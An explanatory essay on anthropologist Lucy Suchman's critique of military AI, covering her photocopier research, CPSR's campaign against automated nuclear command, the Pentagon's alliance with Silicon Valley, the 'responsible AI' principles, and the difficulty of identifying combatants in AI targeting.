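# Lucy Suchman's critique of Silicon Valley's turn to military technology

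## Who is Lucy Suchman, and how did Silicon Valley and the Pentagon draw together?

Lucy Suchman is an American anthropologist who studies how people and machines work together, and a long-standing critic of the use of artificial intelligence in war. She spent two decades at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing laboratory in California, then moved to Lancaster University in England, where she is professor emerita. Computer designers know her best for a study of people struggling with a photocopier, which she did at PARC. She also began opposing automated warfare during those years. More recently, she has followed the growing alliance between American technology companies and the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.

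### Plans and photocopiers

Suchman earned her three degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Malone's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, and did her doctoral research at PARC from around 1980. Many AI researchers at the time thought that people act intelligently by forming a goal, planning the steps to reach it, and carrying them out. If that were right, a computer could interpret people's actions by identifying the plan they were following.

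*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens with two navigators. It was Suchman's dissertation and became a well-known book two years later. The European navigator charts a course before leaving and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off toward a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all action, including the European navigator's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

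In Suchman's account, a plan works something like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will be there to look at it. People consult plans, change them, and cite them afterward to explain what they did, but a plan leaves out the work of fitting it to the circumstances. She called what people actually do "situated action."

Suchman's test case was a large Xerox photocopier that customers had called "too complicated," a complaint that baffled its designers. She watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and ended up as confused as they were, so she turned to video. She and a colleague, Austin Henderson, filmed first-time users of the copier, which now had a computerized "expert help system" to coach them. Some worked in pairs, which helped because people doing a job together tend to say aloud what they think is going on.

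*Plans and Situated Actions* describes how the help system worked. The user first answered questions about the job, and the program treated the answers as a statement of intent and selected a matching plan. It then displayed instructions one screen at a time. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next screen. To avoid redundant instructions, the program checked whether the final step was done, then whether the conditions for that step held, and so on back to the first unmet condition.

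Sometimes this worked very well. One pair, copying a bound document, found that the original was larger than the paper and started again with the size reduced. Because its sensors detected a closed cover, the machine skipped three instructions they had already followed and displayed the one for pressing the start button, as if it remembered their first attempt. It could not detect whether the document was still on the glass.

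To see how much of the users' activity the machine could detect, Suchman laid out her transcripts in four columns: user actions the machine could not detect, user actions it could, the machine's visible behavior, and the designers' rationale. The first column held the users' talk, their pointing, and their puzzling over what a "registration guide" might be. The second held little more than the occasional button press or closed cover, and Suchman wrote that the machine had access to the user as if "through a key-hole."

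Two kinds of trouble followed. In what Suchman called a false alarm, users mistook a normal intermediate stage for a failure, and because the program detected no error, it offered no remedy. In the garden path, which was worse, the user made a mistake that happened to satisfy the sensors. The user naturally took the appearance of the next screen as confirmation, and by the time the error surfaced, its source was difficult or impossible to reconstruct.

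Suchman studied one machine, a copier built on hand-written rules of a kind that modern AI has largely left behind. The study cannot show that no machine will ever do better, and she has not used it that way. In Gross and Suchman's *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), she said she had been careful to avoid programmatic claims about the essential nature of humans and machines. The study still raises the practical question of how much information about a situation any automated system receives, and who notices when a wrong input looks like a right one.

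She later co-founded a research group at PARC where anthropologists and computer scientists worked on prototypes together. By the late 1990s, she told Gross, the laboratory was less and less willing to support research without a quick return, and her manager accused her of being "resistant to change." She left in 1999. At Lancaster, she had room to return to an early interest in anti-militarism, which she traces to coming of age during the Vietnam War.

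### Computer scientists against automated nuclear war

That interest had found its first outlet at PARC, where researchers began an electronic discussion group about the danger of nuclear war in October 1981. One of the organizers, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an early computerized air defense system. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) recounts that the group met regularly, drew in people from Stanford, and named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the summer of 1982. Suchman co-directed the Palo Alto chapter. She told Hendrix in *AI and National Security* (2021) that CPSR's first concern was the automation of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

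Two government programs soon became the group's targets. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against ballistic missiles that the press called "Star Wars." That October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its plan for a Strategic Computing program. *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years and named three initial military uses: an autonomous vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage an aircraft carrier group's battles. DARPA expected events in missile defense to move so fast that they would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

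DARPA's planners knew that computers handled unexpected situations badly. They described a radar, used in a recent conflict, that was supposed to track aircraft through any maneuver. The other side had the same radar and learned to defeat it by sending in four aircraft together, which then split off in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers needed several days to fix the problem. DARPA took this as a reason to build more adaptable machines.

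Ornstein, Suchman and CPSR's first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, drew the opposite lesson from the same weakness. In a 1984 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Finn and DuPont quote, they warned that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations," and argued against using them for decisions whose consequences could be devastating. The photocopier had a similar weakness, but its users could try again after a jam.

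Members of CPSR disagreed about what kind of argument to make. Smith wanted to stick to the technical case, that the systems would not work. Suchman often led discussions of whether the group should also say that building them was wrong. Computer scientists could make the technical case with authority, though better technology can weaken it. The technical case also won them an ally in David Parnas, a software expert who resigned from a missile defense advisory panel because he thought the program's goals were unattainable.

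The campaign did not stop the funding. The missile program cost $22 billion over eight years, by Finn and DuPont's figures, and Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion in a decade. Many computer scientists, including some at PARC, welcomed Strategic Computing. CPSR peaked at 3,100 paying members around 1989. After the Cold War it turned toward online civil liberties, and it dissolved in 2013, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025).

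### The Pentagon comes back to the Valley

Silicon Valley's early growth depended on military money. Into the 1960s the armed forces bought about half of the region's silicon chips, and in the 1980s Lockheed's missile division still employed 24,000 people there, nearly twice as many as Intel. These ties weakened in the 1990s. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts a 1993 dinner at which a senior Pentagon official told defense executives to expect deep and lasting cuts. A wave of mergers followed, while the new internet companies found that consumers were better customers than the military.

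Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, calls this separation the "Great Schism." Palantir has an interest in describing it that way because it sells products meant to close the gap. Lockheed never left Silicon Valley, and Washington kept granting the Valley tax breaks and visas in exchange for campaign money. Still, many engineers did distrust the government by the early 2010s, and Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance in 2013 deepened that distrust.

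The Pentagon began trying to repair its relationship with Silicon Valley in April 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford and announced a Pentagon office in the Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. Carter's deputy, Robert Work, made the strategic argument, known as the Third Offset, that the United States should use AI and automation to outmatch the technology of China and Russia.

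The new office's most lasting contribution may have been a way of buying things through an old type of contract, the "other transaction," to which standard contracting rules do not apply. The method came from Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, who had noticed a short passage in a 2016 defense law that let a company move from a successful prototype straight to production under such a contract, with no new competition. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they totaled $18 billion. The agreements are fast but hard to track, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had.

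Several new bodies followed the office:

- The Defense Innovation Board (2016) brought outside advisers to the defense secretary. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) also lists Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson among its past members, and credits it with pushing the Pentagon toward cloud computing and a set of AI ethics principles.
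- Project Maven (2017) set out to analyze drone video automatically. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran it.
- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (2018) had the job of spreading AI through the armed forces. Shanahan became its first head.
- The National Security Commission on AI (2018) advised Congress and the president, and delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt chaired this too, with Work as vice chair.

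Suchman, who has followed these bodies since 2016, pointed out the recurring names to Hendrix. She called Work "a major technophile within the military." She noted that the commission's members came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the intelligence agencies' investment firm In-Q-Tel, the defense and intelligence agencies, and universities with large Pentagon grants. Schmidt drew particular criticism because he was urging the government to spend more on military AI while investing in AI startups through his own venture capital firm.

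### What Palantir and Anduril sell

Older contractors build ships, aircraft and missiles to the government's specifications. Five of them (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. The newer defense-tech companies start from software and tend to develop a product with venture capital before looking for a military buyer.

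Palantir, founded in 2003 with early backing from In-Q-Tel, sells software that combines data agencies hold in separate places, so that analysts and commanders can search it and act on it. Its best-known military product is the Maven Smart System, which is used to follow battles and recognize targets. Anduril, founded in 2017, sells software along with drones, missiles and other weapons designed to operate with a good deal of autonomy.

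The newcomers do differ from the old firms, but the contrast is easy to overstate. The big five now invest in defense startups through their own venture arms, and the newcomers are still small. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine prominent AI companies and found the Pentagon had earmarked $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. But venture investment in defense technology is growing quickly, from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025.

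### From Maven to the classified networks

Google, an early Maven contractor, let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon's cloud division and, later, the AI company Anthropic continued the work. Maven is now a permanent program with long-term funding, and in March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said it was in use across the department.

The makers of general-purpose AI models became more involved with the Pentagon in 2025. That July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had absorbed the Joint AI Center, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the sums actually paid may be much lower. In the spring of 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to make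 their AI available on classified networks. The public knows little about the terms of these agreements.

The Defense Innovation Board had lost its members before this happened. Bloomberg had become its chair in 2022, and GovCon Wire's *DOD Announces 7 New Members of Defense Innovation Board* lists the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the members. In January 2025 the board was still recommending a bigger budget for the Silicon Valley office (Albon, 2025, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). Bloomberg, Hoffman and two others resigned around Donald Trump's return to the presidency (Bertuca, 2025, *Bloomberg and others exit DOD advisory boards*). In April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the remaining members of the Pentagon's main advisory boards, citing a need for "fresh thinking" (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group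 members*).

On January 29, 2026, Hegseth ordered the board to merge with the older Defense Science Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the merger as a way to fix slow and overlapping advice. The department later named 33 members of the merged board. Schmidt, Shanahan and Work are not among them. At least eight are retired military officers, and the members also include former Pentagon officials and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire.

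Hegseth's new appointees to the Defense Policy Board, a separate panel that dates from 1985, include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*. Some industry figures now hold positions in the Army rather than only advising. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril executive, is under secretary of the Army, and Palantir's Sankar has taken the oath as an Army officer, alongside Meta's Andrew Bosworth and two men who have held senior posts at OpenAI.

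## Why does Suchman object to the alliance?

Suchman set out her objections most directly in the spring of 2021, just after the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) published its *Final Report*, of about 750 pages. In an article for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, she listed six premises that she thought the commissioners had never examined. She then talked them through with Hendrix. She said the questions she considered most fundamental had never been discussed.

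### Six premises

The commissioners assumed that national security comes from military advantage, and that military advantage now comes from leading in AI. Suchman disputes both assumptions. She told Hendrix that, as an American, she does not feel safer because her country dominates the world. She finds it strange to call the United States vulnerable when it spends as much on defense as the next ten military powers together and has roughly 800 bases. She also thinks American militarism helps create the hostility it is meant to guard against. She does grant, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, that there are "valid reasons that military forces exist in today's world."

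The spending comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country can outspend everyone and still fall behind in one technology. The 2026 war with Iran supports Suchman's case better. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Yet Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again. If he is right, a military can become much faster at hitting targets without achieving its war aims. That would not settle whether the country would be safer with less AI than its rivals.

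Suchman also denied that the commission was independent. Eric Schmidt, its chair, had told a public meeting that "we ended up with a representative team of America." Suchman replied that its members all stood to gain from more AI funding. She accepted that they had relevant expertise but thought they had started out "already convinced that artificial intelligence is the answer to everything."

Some of that conviction came from Congress, which had told the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, a phrase quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. NSCAI noted in its own defense that Congress and the executive branch had nominated the 15 commissioners. But a panel with that assignment was unlikely to recommend against AI, whoever sat on it.

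Another premise was that AI is one coherent technology. Suchman called AI "largely a marketing term" for increasingly sophisticated data analysis. At a press conference whose transcript she read, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, struggled to define AI even though he expected it to spread throughout the Defense Department. Asked for examples, he mentioned the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Suchman observed that those services have a constant supply of fresh, well-formatted data, and that nobody gets hurt if Netflix suggests a bad film; war offers neither advantage. Jon Lindsay, a scholar who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq, similarly argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that may not exist in war.

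The commissioners had partly conceded this point in NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), writing that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" and borrowing Thomas Edison's description of electricity, "a field of fields." Suchman's own definition has aged badly. "Data analytics" describes a film recommendation well enough but barely describes Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system in the Iran war, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Suchman's better point, that success at one task is weak evidence of success at a very different one, still holds for the newer technology.

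The commissioners also assumed that the United States was in an arms race with China. Suchman thinks that talk of a race helps to create one. Once officials and companies describe a race, investment in AI looks necessary, and the government invests. The rival then responds, a step she mostly leaves implicit, and its response makes the description true. In her part of Allen, Prainsack and Suchman's *Re-Engaging Technoscience in and beyond Science and Technology Studies* (2025), she calls this "circular reasoning." She told Hendrix that arms races have always served the people who make weapons.

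This is a plausible account of how a race accelerates, but Suchman does not show that American talk caused China's program, and China may have had its own reasons. Even if the talk did start the race, stopping the talk would not necessarily end it. Suchman wants the two countries to de-escalate together, which requires China's agreement.

Suchman describes a similar loop in her argument about autonomous weapons. The commission warned that AI would "compress decision timeframes from minutes to seconds" and strain human cognition. Suchman agreed that automation speeds up fighting. But the commissioners concluded that people who could not keep up would need more automation, which would speed up the fighting again. She would rather governments made agreements that slow things down and leave time for second thoughts. In the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, she said that as processing gets faster,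 the chance to ask where data came from and whether it is valid basically disappears.

Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 shared the worry that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A ship's crew with a missile coming at them cannot apply Suchman's remedy of slowing the fight down, so governments would have to agree on limits beforehand. When Suchman spoke to Hendrix, about 30 countries supported a ban on autonomous weapons and the United States opposed one.

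She called such weapons "in no way inevitable" and a matter of political will. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, using AI to find their target with no operator in control. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that developers had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters. One went off course and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. Governments can still ban these weapons, but it is too late to prevent their first use.

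In Suchman's reading, the commissioners' remaining premise was that every limitation of AI is a reason to spend more. She thinks some limitations should make a government hesitate. More money may produce better sensors, but she doubts it can give machines a reliable way to tell who is a combatant.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Suchman later looked for the same habit in a much larger set of documents. She worked with David Gray Widder, who had trained in software engineering, and Sireesh Gururaja, a doctoral student who studied how computers process language. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) began with 46,175 grant solicitations from a US government database, in which agencies describe research they hope to fund. The Pentagon had issued 9,292 of them. The researchers kept only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

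That is far too many to read closely, so they used software to decide where to look:

- They built a database that they could search by keyword, date and agency.
- They grouped solicitations whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year. This picked out programs that the Pentagon reissues regularly.
- They fitted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into themes according to which words tend to occur together, and settled on 40 themes.

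They then read three recurring programs, all classed as basic research, over time. To see what the Pentagon wanted on the battlefield, they searched for "AI" in solicitations from its research agency, DARPA. They got 101 results, dated March 2010 to June 2023, and chose some for close reading.

Many academics find military money easier to accept for basic research, which in theory has no particular use in view. Widder and colleagues found the label misleading. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" work without specific applications, but requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs." It suggests that studies of neural activity could help with "the integration of the warfighters and future AI agents." Applicants therefore have to start thinking about what the military could do with their results.

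The researchers also identified a formula they call "one small problem." The writer of a funding call praises a method, observes that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. This makes both past spending and the next round look worthwhile. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* gives the example of a 2011 Pentagon program that sought better game theory because the existing kind described "emotionless geniuses" rather than "average people with emotions."

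But nearly every grant call in every field has this form, because funders avoid problems that are already solved or look hopeless. Widder and colleagues did not compare the Pentagon with civilian funders, so they cannot show that it relies on the formula more than others do. They also found a counterexample. In 2017 and 2018, Pentagon officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. That changed around 2020, in what the researchers describe as a rehabilitation of AI's image without clear public successes in military use. They cite a 2021 call whose writers predicted, with no evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Still, that prediction looks much less rash in 2026 than it did then, and officials may have changed their minds because deep learning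 was improving quickly.

The paper's main idea is mutual enlistment, in which the Pentagon draws academics into its problems while academics' methods and enthusiasms shape what the Pentagon thinks it needs. For example, when officials revised the 2013 call for Minerva, a program that funds social science, they changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation," the name of an algorithm popular with computer scientists at the time. This is weak evidence, since the phrase could just mean the spread of beliefs. The changes in the Vannevar Bush program's neuroscience topic are more convincing. In 2016 its organizers wanted brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries, but they later wanted the interfaces to connect soldiers to AI systems.

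The DARPA calls are more openly military. In 2010 the agency asked for a "smart camera" that could ride on an unmanned vehicle, report events such as a person leaving a building, and predict what would happen next. A diagram shows a boy carrying a box toward a soldier, and the camera is expected to infer that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot him. By 2022 DARPA was asking for a system that would learn from a human analyst, which Widder and colleagues take as a possible admission that the earlier plan was too ambitious. In a 2019 call, DARPA sought "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance." Widder and colleagues respond with the same comparison of military budgets that Suchman had used against the commission.

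This is evidence of what officials wanted. The researchers did not study who won the grants, what the winners discovered, or whether any of it reached a battlefield, and they acknowledge that contract records would deepen the work. They call their readings "indicative" and say they are not trying to establish anyone's intent. Another team could have picked different calls from the 101 and formed a different impression.

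### The picture on the commander's screen

Suchman explains the appeal of these projects with a concept from the social study of science, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is a shared picture of a desirable future that justifies investment in particular technologies. Her example is Palantir's AI platform for managing battles, which gives commanders a dashboard with a chat window. Palantir, which signed a $480 million contract with the Army in 2024, promises commanders a real-time picture of the battlefield.

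In Allen and colleagues, Suchman objects that the alliance treats the battlefield as if it already consisted of data waiting to be collected. Somebody has to choose which signals to gather and how to label them, and those choices can't be seen in the finished picture. Similarly, the photocopier she studied failed to detect most of what its users were doing.

The picture is much older than Palantir. Suchman recalls in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) that General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted in 1969 that the battlefield would be automated within ten years. American forces had meanwhile scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the main North Vietnamese supply route, hoping to find and destroy whatever moved there. She calls that operation an infamous failure. But in *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), she finds the same hope in the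 commission's plans, now promoted by "an alliance of military technophiles and commercial entrepreneurs."

Many inventions disappoint people for decades before they work, so the failure in Vietnam does not mean that Palantir's software fails. The idea of an imaginary helps explain why governments buy systems based on promises, but only testing can show whether those promises are true. Suchman rightly complains that the Pentagon publishes too little for outsiders to judge.

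Suchman has written only briefly about Anduril. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, she quotes the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, predicting that soldiers will be "superheroes who have the power of perfect omniscience" over their area. Other scholars have looked at the company more closely. *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* examines the virtual product demonstrations of Palantir and Anduril and argues that both companies present algorithmic warfare as clean and controllable.

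### The case for the alliance

Advocates of defense technology start with deterrence. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, the commissioners expected AI to be among the "tools of first resort" in future conflicts because rivals were already developing it. If China could find and strike targets much faster than the United States, it might attack a neighbor on the assumption that Washington would stay out. A strong American force could deter that attack. This argument can hold even if American foreign policy is unwise and AI is flawed, provided that weakness would be more dangerous.

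Whatever started its effort, China is marshaling its technology and industry to become a world-class military power, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, while cheap, partly autonomous drones are changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. Widder and colleagues cite researchers who think Americans have exaggerated China's progress in AI. A defense planner could accept that and still worry, since new weapons take years to develop and a mistake might be hard to reverse.

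Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that AI weapons have reached their "Oppenheimer moment," after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. In *The Technological Republic*, written with Nicholas Zamiska, he scolds Silicon Valley for its lack of ambition and argues that software engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their success possible. According to *Collective Property, Private Control* in the London Review of Books, the book doubles as a sales brochure. But Karp's commercial interest doesn't determine whether his argument about obligation is sound.

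Karp's colleague Shyam Sankar makes a more practical argument, writing that software is "the most important and malleable weapons system" (quoted in *The War Over Defense Tech*). A company can change a program far faster than a shipyard can change a ship. Sankar's side of the industry wants to take guaranteed contracts away from the big contractors and make everyone compete. Critics of the old military-industrial complex have complained about those contractors for decades. Executives from Palantir and Anduril also say that the war industry's supply chains have become fragile and that armies should treat many weapons as consumables, according to Shortform's *The Companies Changing Warfare Forever* (2026).

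The founders of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office had worried about speed as well. Commercial technology was changing faster than the Pentagon could write a contract for it, and a startup could run out of money while it waited. The office's quicker contracts helped but did not solve the problem, and Steckler still counts eight bottlenecks to military AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thinks the department has understood the importance of AI but failed to act. "What they need to do is to get out of bed," he says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

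Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, made a moral argument too. He told a public meeting in 2021 that soldiers misidentify targets and kill the wrong people, and that AI might make fewer such mistakes. He called this a hypothesis "to be proven," and said there was "a moral imperative to at least pursue" it. Suchman replies that automated systems reproduce the flawed categories and data that people give them. Her reply is a good reason to test Work's hypothesis before relying on it, but he had already asked for research.

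Advocates also say that the government needs advisers who understand the technology, and Suchman's own evidence supports this. She told Hendrix that many people in the department did not understand AI and assumed that somebody else did. Shanahan, who was in charge of spreading AI, could not easily define it. In 2021 most of the people who could have helped him worked for technology companies or for universities with Pentagon grants.

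### Interested advisers

Palantir and Anduril gain when Washington accepts this case. Both have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, according to the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI*. The case could still be right, but the companies' financial interest is a reason to have it assessed by someone who doesn't stand to profit.

On several points, the second opinions support the companies. Steckler's paper comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that doesn't sell drones, and he treats slow adoption as a problem to solve. The commissioners warned that the consolidation of the AI industry threatened the country, as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* describes, so they did not simply recommend whatever suited large technology firms. Gururaja's funding did not determine his opinions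 either. The military partly funded his work while he was helping to write *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, though it did not fund that project.

Even Pentagon officials now worry about their suppliers' influence. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, concluded from this that no single company should control the military's rules. Unlike Suchman, who wants more restrictions on the military, Michael wanted fewer.

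Her conflict-of-interest argument is strongest when it concerns what advisers leave out. Anyone can check a figure for Chinese military spending, whoever supplies it, but a missing alternative, such as spending the same money on diplomacy, is much harder to notice when everyone on the panel has come to discuss how to develop AI.

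## Why does she distrust "responsible AI" in the military?

"Responsible AI" usually refers to principles and procedures meant to keep AI lawful, reliable and under human responsibility. The Pentagon's version came from Eric Schmidt's Defense Innovation Board. Pentagon leaders asked the board for it in July 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, a month after protests led Google to give up Project Maven. The board presented its proposals in October 2019.

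The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* followed 15 months of work. The board held two public listening sessions and three roundtables, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and consulted more than 100 experts, among them human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired four-star generals. It also tried out its draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. It recommended that the Pentagon's use of AI be:

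- Responsible: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for what the systems do.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand the systems and can audit their methods and data.
- Reliable: each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life.
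- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and there is a way to shut down one that misbehaves.

The Pentagon adopted the principles on February 24, 2020. AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) describes this as an attempt to persuade American technology companies to work with the military. Suchman told the Associated Press, in a report PBS published as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project," meaning that they would improve the Pentagon's image without changing much. "The word 'appropriate' is open to a lot of interpretations," she said. Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI center, replied that the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. He also said the principles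 were helping to win back the technology industry.

That last remark supports Suchman's suspicion about the motive, but principles can be good public relations and still restrain people. The board's assurance that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities" is stronger evidence for her distrust. However, enforcing the rule on reliability would mean keeping any system that failed its tests out of use.

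At the board's listening session at Stanford in April 2019, a Pentagon lawyer named Charles Allen argued that weapons with automatic target recognition could strike more accurately and harm fewer civilians (C4ISRNET, 2019). Suchman asked the board to distinguish between firing a bullet precisely at a person and knowing that the person is a lawful target. Deciding who counts as a combatant, she said, had become "more problematic for humans to address than it has ever been before." None of the five principles the board later wrote deals with that decision. The board left it to the law of war, which already requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians.

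### Hitting a target and choosing one

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman argues that advocates of precision weapons confuse hitting a target precisely with identifying it correctly. A missile can land exactly where its operator aimed it and kill someone who should never have been a target. Better guidance doesn't prevent this. In 2010, American forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed 23 unarmed people whom a network of drone crews, analysts and troops had misidentified despite having live video.

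She finds a similar distinction in David Parnas's 1980s criticism of missile defense. Engineers may be able to verify that software meets its specification, but the specification can still be wrong about the world.

More information does not necessarily help either. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) describes how his special operations task force found and attacked alleged insurgents in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. The process reinforced the unit's narrow view of the province without clarifying the local politics. Suchman takes this as evidence that a military organization can become very good at producing targets while misunderstanding the place where it is fighting.

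She is especially doubtful about "activity-based intelligence," which the head of an American spy agency promoted in 2013 as a way to use the large volume of drone video. A Northrop Grumman executive explained that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible," and motion is the first sign of activity. Suchman notes that this is convenient, because changes between video frames are what software can detect. Software may be able to tell that a truck has left its usual route before anyone knows why.

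### Who decides what a combatant is?

In her chapter "Il/legal War," in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman points out that the Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. She concludes that nobody has a definition that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. "Combatant" is a legal status that can change within minutes if a fighter surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A program that recognizes cats, by contrast, learns from pictures people have labeled, and people rarely disagree about whether something is a cat.

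This matters for testing as well as training, because a tester measures accuracy by comparing a program's answers with labels that someone assigned. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refining Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative* quotes a description of the administration's method, which "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants." A program trained and tested on labels like those could get an almost perfect score by identifying military-age men, without distinguishing combatants from civilians.

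Suchman's favorite example is the "ISIS pickup truck," one of 38 categories into which people sorted 150,000 images for Maven's early training data. UT Austin School of Information's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* describes her still using it in a lecture on AI targeting in Iran and elsewhere. The example shows well how a category can build in a conclusion, but it dates from the late 2010s and is poor evidence about what Maven can do now.

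Her argument also applies much better to people than to equipment, because there is seldom much dispute about whether something is a tank. In Issues in Science and Technology, she recounts a 2023 claim by Ukrainian developers that their drones could identify 64 types of Russian "military objects."

### Where the 2 percent comes from

Suchman's main statistical evidence comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan. She counts 3,341 deaths from 2004 through 2015. Only 52 of the dead, or 1.6 percent, were "high profile" targets, whom she calls "the actual targets of the attacks" in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Another 190 were children, and 534 were other identified civilians. The remaining 2,565 people, more than three-quarters of the total, were categorized as "other."

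She credits the figures to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London and refers readers to a chart by the design studio Pitch Interactive. For each strike, the studio averaged the bureau's lowest and highest estimates of the number killed, according to its *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*. It got the list of high-profile targets from the New America Foundation.

Peter Bergen, New America's director of national security studies, gave the Senate nearly the same percentage. In *Drone Wars* (2013), he counts 55 dead militant leaders, about 2 percent of all the deaths up to April 2013. But he thought most of the others were also militants, mainly lower-ranking members of the Taliban. An army can deliberately attack foot soldiers, so Suchman is wrong to treat the leaders as the only real targets.

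Nobody can say with confidence how many of the "other" people were fighters. New America relied on news reports, and reporters often got their information from Pakistani officials. The studio's Wesley Grubbs says in Popular Science's *Who Are The Casualties Of America’s Drone Strikes?* that many of them "are actually civilians," but according to his own website, they may all be militants. Bergen compares three estimates of the civilian share of the dead: 5.8 percent from the Long War Journal, 10.6 percent from New America, and 16 to 25 percent from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

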